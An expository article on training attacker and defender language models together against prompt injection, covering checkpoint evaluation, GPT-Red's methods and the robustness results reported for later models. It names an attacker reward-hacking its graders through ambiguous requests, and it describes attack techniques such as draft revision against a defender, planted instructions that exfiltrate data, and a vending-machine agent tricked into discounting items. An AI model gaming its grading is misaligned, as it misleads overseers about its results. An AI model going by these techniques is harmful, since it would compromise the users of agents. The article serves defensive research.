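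A fixed grid also can't reward a strategy it doesn't contain. DACE's cells describe single messages, and X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks still succeeded on 79.1% of goals against the DACE defender, compared with 94.9% against the original model. PIPETTE can add strategies nobody listed, but it relies on a language model to recognize them. He and colleagues did not check that model's grades against human judgments, so an attacker might earn the reward with a familiar trick that the model mistakes for a new one.

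## Measuring whether both sides are improving

The remedies so far all aim to keep an attacker and a defender improving together. The attack success rate during training is a poor measure of whether both are improving, because it compares the attacker only with the current defender. If the rate stays at 30% for 1,000 steps, both sides may be improving at the same speed, both may have stopped learning, or they may be cycling through the same strategies.

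A pursuer's score depends on the evaders it meets, so if the evaders are also improving, it can get much better at pursuit without its score rising. Researchers in evolutionary computing call this the Red Queen problem, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Cliff and Miller studied it with simulated pursuers and evaders in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995). They addressed it by testing current individuals against opponents from earlier generations.

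### Playing saved attackers against saved defenders

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Developers who keep checkpoints of both sides can play every attacker against every defender. Take an invented run in which the training curve never leaves 30%. If both sides are improving, the attack success rates might look like this:

| | Early defender | Middle defender | Late defender |
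|---|---|---|---|
| **Early attacker** | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| **Middle attacker** | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **Late attacker** | 85% | 60% | 30% |

If the two sides are cycling, they might look like this:

| | Early defender | Middle defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early attacker** | 30% | 5% | 70% |
| **Middle attacker** | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| **Late attacker** | 5% | 70% | 30% |

The training curve contains only the diagonal, which is the same in both tables. Each row shows one attacker's success rate as the defender trains. In the first table, the early attacker's success rate falls from 30% to 3%. In the second, it falls to 5% and then rises to 70%, because the late defender can no longer block the early attacks.

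Each column shows the attacker's progress against one defender. The late attacker succeeds against the early defender 85% of the time in the first table but only 5% in the second, which is worse than the early attacker did. If neither side had learned anything, all nine figures would be close to 30%.

These tables take many games to fill. Ten checkpoints per side make 100 pairings, and with 100 attacks per pairing, a rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell 5% from 70%, but not 25% from 30%. If a cycle takes 200 steps and the program saves a checkpoint every 200 steps, every checkpoint comes from the same point in the cycle, and the table looks as if neither side learned anything. Saving at irregular intervals avoids this.

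Developers also must choose between replaying old attacks and letting the old attacker write new ones. Replayed attacks test only whether the defender still blocks attacks it has faced before. If the old attacker writes new attacks and can try drafts first, it may find a weakness in a defender it never trained against.

### When almost no attack works

A checkpoint table is less useful when the late defender blocks nearly everything, because the near-zero figures in that defender's column could mean either that it is robust or that every attacker in the run is weak in the same way. The Go programs that beat the attackers they trained against still lost to new attackers.

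Researchers can test a defender's robustness by freezing it and training against it a new attacker that took no part in the original run. Suppose two defenders each block 99% of their own attacker's attempts. If, after the same amount of training, a new attacker succeeds 2% of the time against the first and 60% of the time against the second, the first is much more robust, even though the two original training curves ended at the same point.

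In this test, a single reliable attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failure shows only that this attacker found none with the training and attempts it had. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the attacker's true success rate is probably below 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). That limit applies only to the attacker tested, and another might succeed every time.

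A fresh attacker can also fail because of disengagement, which the researchers who attacked KataGo avoided by starting with weaker versions of the program.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attackers who adapt to a defense can break many published defenses. One example is Meta-SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore planted instructions. Its developers reported that fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, but Chen, Peng and colleagues reported in *SecPO* (2026) that the strongest adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time.

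A defense can do far better if it trains on stronger attacks. Chen and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the best of 240 candidate attacks for each example, and changed the training objective so that it no longer held the model close to its undefended version. They tested the model against three adaptive attacks, one of which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the defender. The highest attack success rate was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. When one of the attacks had 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task, it succeeded on 8.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign.

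### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI built GPT-Red to protect models that people use. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a collection of OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. The training also included ordinary tasks to keep GPT-Red honest and good at following instructions.

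Each round pairs GPT-Red with one defender and a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. To test a draft attack, GPT-Red calls a tool that inserts it into the defender's input and returns what the defender did. It can also write code to try many variants at once. The program discards the defender's trial runs, so the defender trains only on the final attack.

Revising an attack in this way works better than making repeated independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues compared the two methods using a fixed attacker and the same number of attempts. Revision broke more test cases, and its advantage was largest when the attacker could query the defender many times.

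GPT-Red's access is mostly like a real outsider's. It can change one tool result or a small set of unprotected files, and it usually sees only the user's latest message and the original content of the place it will alter. It has a limited number of trial runs and can't look inside the defender's network. But it often sees the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text, which an outsider normally wouldn't. Those probabilities can show that a failed draft came close, which helps when every attempt scores zero.

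The automatic checks on submissions can also reject attacks that are in the wrong format or too long. In tasks about harmful requests, they reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a translation, because a successful one would give the user nothing new.

Attackers still achieved some degenerate wins. They learned to write requests for which a reasonable reply would break the letter of a rule, so the checking code counted the reply as a failure by the defender. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI changed the grading for later tests to remove such ambiguities.

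### Attack success that rises and falls

Wallace and colleagues studied the training process itself in smaller experiments on direct prompt injection, in which a user's message tries to override higher-ranking instructions. The attacker was an internal model that doesn't refuse requests, and the defender was a small GPT-5 model. Attack success rose when the attacker found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to block it. The attacker started with simple commands to ignore earlier instructions and only later used more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning.

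Wallace and colleagues describe these dynamics as healthy, but a cycle would produce the same rises and dips. Their checkpoint table is better evidence of improvement. On one task, later attackers did better against nearly every defender checkpoint, whereas a cycling attacker would have done worse against some of the older defenders.

The defenders improved as well. Their robustness to attacks outside the training set rose almost steadily, and in these runs a learning attacker produced stronger defenders than frozen attackers did. Similarly, attackers that trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to settle on one strategy than attackers that trained against a learning defender.

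All of this evidence comes from the smaller runs, on one family of tasks. It makes steady progress in the full GPT-Red run more plausible but doesn't establish it.

### Training against many defenders

Wallace and colleagues had seen attacks collapse when the attacker trained against a single learning defender, so they trained it against many defenders, chosen to be robust to different attacks.

A small example shows why this could work. Suppose three defenders have different weaknesses. A general attack works 40% of the time on each. Each of three specialized attacks works 70% of the time on a different defender and 10% on the other two. An attacker that can't tell the defenders apart averages 30% with any specialized attack, so it does best by always using the general one. An attacker that can test drafts first can work out which defender it faces and then succeed 70% of the time. To do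 this, it must keep all three specialized attacks, whereas it would need only one against a single defender.

The example suggests that the attacker needs both more defenders and a way to probe them, which GPT-Red's testing tool provides.

To check whether attackers specialize, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. They took the attacks it found against each defender and replayed them against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so the attacker had adapted at least some of them to particular opponents.

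This is limited evidence of varied strategies, because two attacks can share a strategy and still fool different models because of their wording. The defenders in this test were also frozen, and Wallace and colleagues give no measurements of the collapse they saw with a single defender. The nine-defender test therefore shows that the attacker adapts, but not how much variety the extra defenders add.

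### How strong an attacker GPT-Red became

GPT-Red's best-known test uses scenarios from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Indirect injections are planted in outside material, such as an email, rather than in the user's own message. OpenAI's *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026) reports that on an internal copy of the competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. None of these scenarios had appeared in GPT-Red's training.

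Some of GPT-Red's strength comes from the testing tool. Without the tool, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors, and with it GPT-5.5 did much better, though not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

Another test used ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, with three runs per attacker. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A developer who tested the agent only with an untrained attacker like GPT-5.5 would have thought it safer than it was.

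GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Because GPT-Red was not learning alongside GPT-5.6, the results show the value of a strong attacker but don't directly test co-training.

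| Test | Who wrote the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, unseen datasets, and agentic coding | GPT-Red | The attacks, the datasets or the whole field | Blocked over 50% on every test and 89% on the best |
| New attacks on the competition scenarios | GPT-Red, testing drafts on GPT-5.6 | The scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original attacks from the competition | People | The scenarios and the attacks | None succeeded |
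| Text that imitates the defender's reasoning | An attacker specializing in this | Probably only the individual attacks | Blocked 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

GPT-5.6 did worst on the tests in the first row, which are the most demanding. For one of these tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept all agentic coding tasks out of its robustness training. GPT-5.6 failed on at least 11% of attacks in each of these tests, so the figure of under 4% doesn't hold in general. Some of the failures may come from errors in the labels or rewards, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests.

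The figure of under 4% is also an average per attempt, while the 84% for GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol's average is consistent with very different shares of scenarios in which at least one attack works. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once in 44% of them. If attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest, that share would be only 3.77% after 15 attempts.

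Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others, but more attempts still raised the success rate substantially.

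The improvement on text that imitates the defender's reasoning is large and probably real, but this type of attack was already known. An early version of GPT-Red discovered it, and OpenAI could then train later models against it. The result shows that the defender learned to resist an attack that the attacker had found, much as KataGo learned to beat the original looping attack.

GPT-Red's low success against GPT-5.6 is an example of the near-zero case. GPT-Red could revise its drafts after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, which makes it a much harder opponent than a fixed list of attacks. But GPT-Red's training had ended before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so unlike a fresh attacker, it could not learn new strategies against the finished model.

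The human attacks avoid this problem because they came from outside OpenAI. But they were a fixed collection from late 2025, and fixed collections go out of date quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000 on the company's older test of attacks planted in connected services such as email. But GPT-Red reliably broke the same model.

GPT-5.6 could in principle have become safer by doing less of what users ask. OpenAI reports that its ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that tests found no problem with needless refusals, but doesn't publish the figures. GPT-Red's reward design also discourages this, since a defender has to complete the user's task as well as ignore the attack to earn its reward.

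The gains did not clearly extend beyond prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as resistant as its predecessors to conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. GPT-Red had trained less on that kind of attack.

### Later models and outside tests

OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 adds little evidence, because the only prompt-injection test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the older one for connected services, on which the model again scored 1.000. Results for the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, are more informative. OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra blocked 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attack success per attempt therefore fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra blocked 99.99% of direct attacks.

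These figures show that the gains lasted into the next model, at least against this attacker, but not how much of the improvement would survive a stronger one. OpenAI introduced these tests for GPT-5.6, and the card's prompt-injection results include no attacker trained against the finished Astra. As the success rate approaches zero, it also becomes harder to tell from the same test whether the defender has improved or the attacker is outdated.

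Gray Swan, an outside company, has tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the attackers' goals, was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. This is a clear improvement, though smaller than the one in OpenAI's own test. Part of it may come from added safeguards, which were switched on in the Astra version Gray Swan tested.

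The 27.0% result is the most useful check on GPT-5.6's earlier results. It had blocked every human attack from the 2025 competition, but attacks from the 2026 competitions often worked. More tries and a tougher selection may explain part of the difference. But the new attacks predated GPT-5.6's release, so nobody had designed them for it, and an attacker who could study the model would probably do better. Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on the test, and OpenAI published the results.

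Results for GPT-5.5 show how much a model's measured security depends on the attacker. Chen and colleagues found it about as secure as their own model, which resisted 800 adaptive attempts on more than 90% of AgentDojo tasks. But GPT-Red reliably found attacks that worked on GPT-5.5. The tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but anyone who had run only the first test would have thought GPT-5.5 was nearly safe. Outsiders can't repeat the second test because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse.

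Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful help from a model, has been less steady. Astra resisted them better than GPT-5.6 did, including when the attackers had been kept out of its training. But OpenAI reported regressions in jailbreak resistance for the later GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The gains against prompt injection may have lasted, since a model can lose one kind of resistance and keep the other. If jailbreak resistance recovers, it will be hard to judge the improvement without also knowing how often the models refuse harmless requests.
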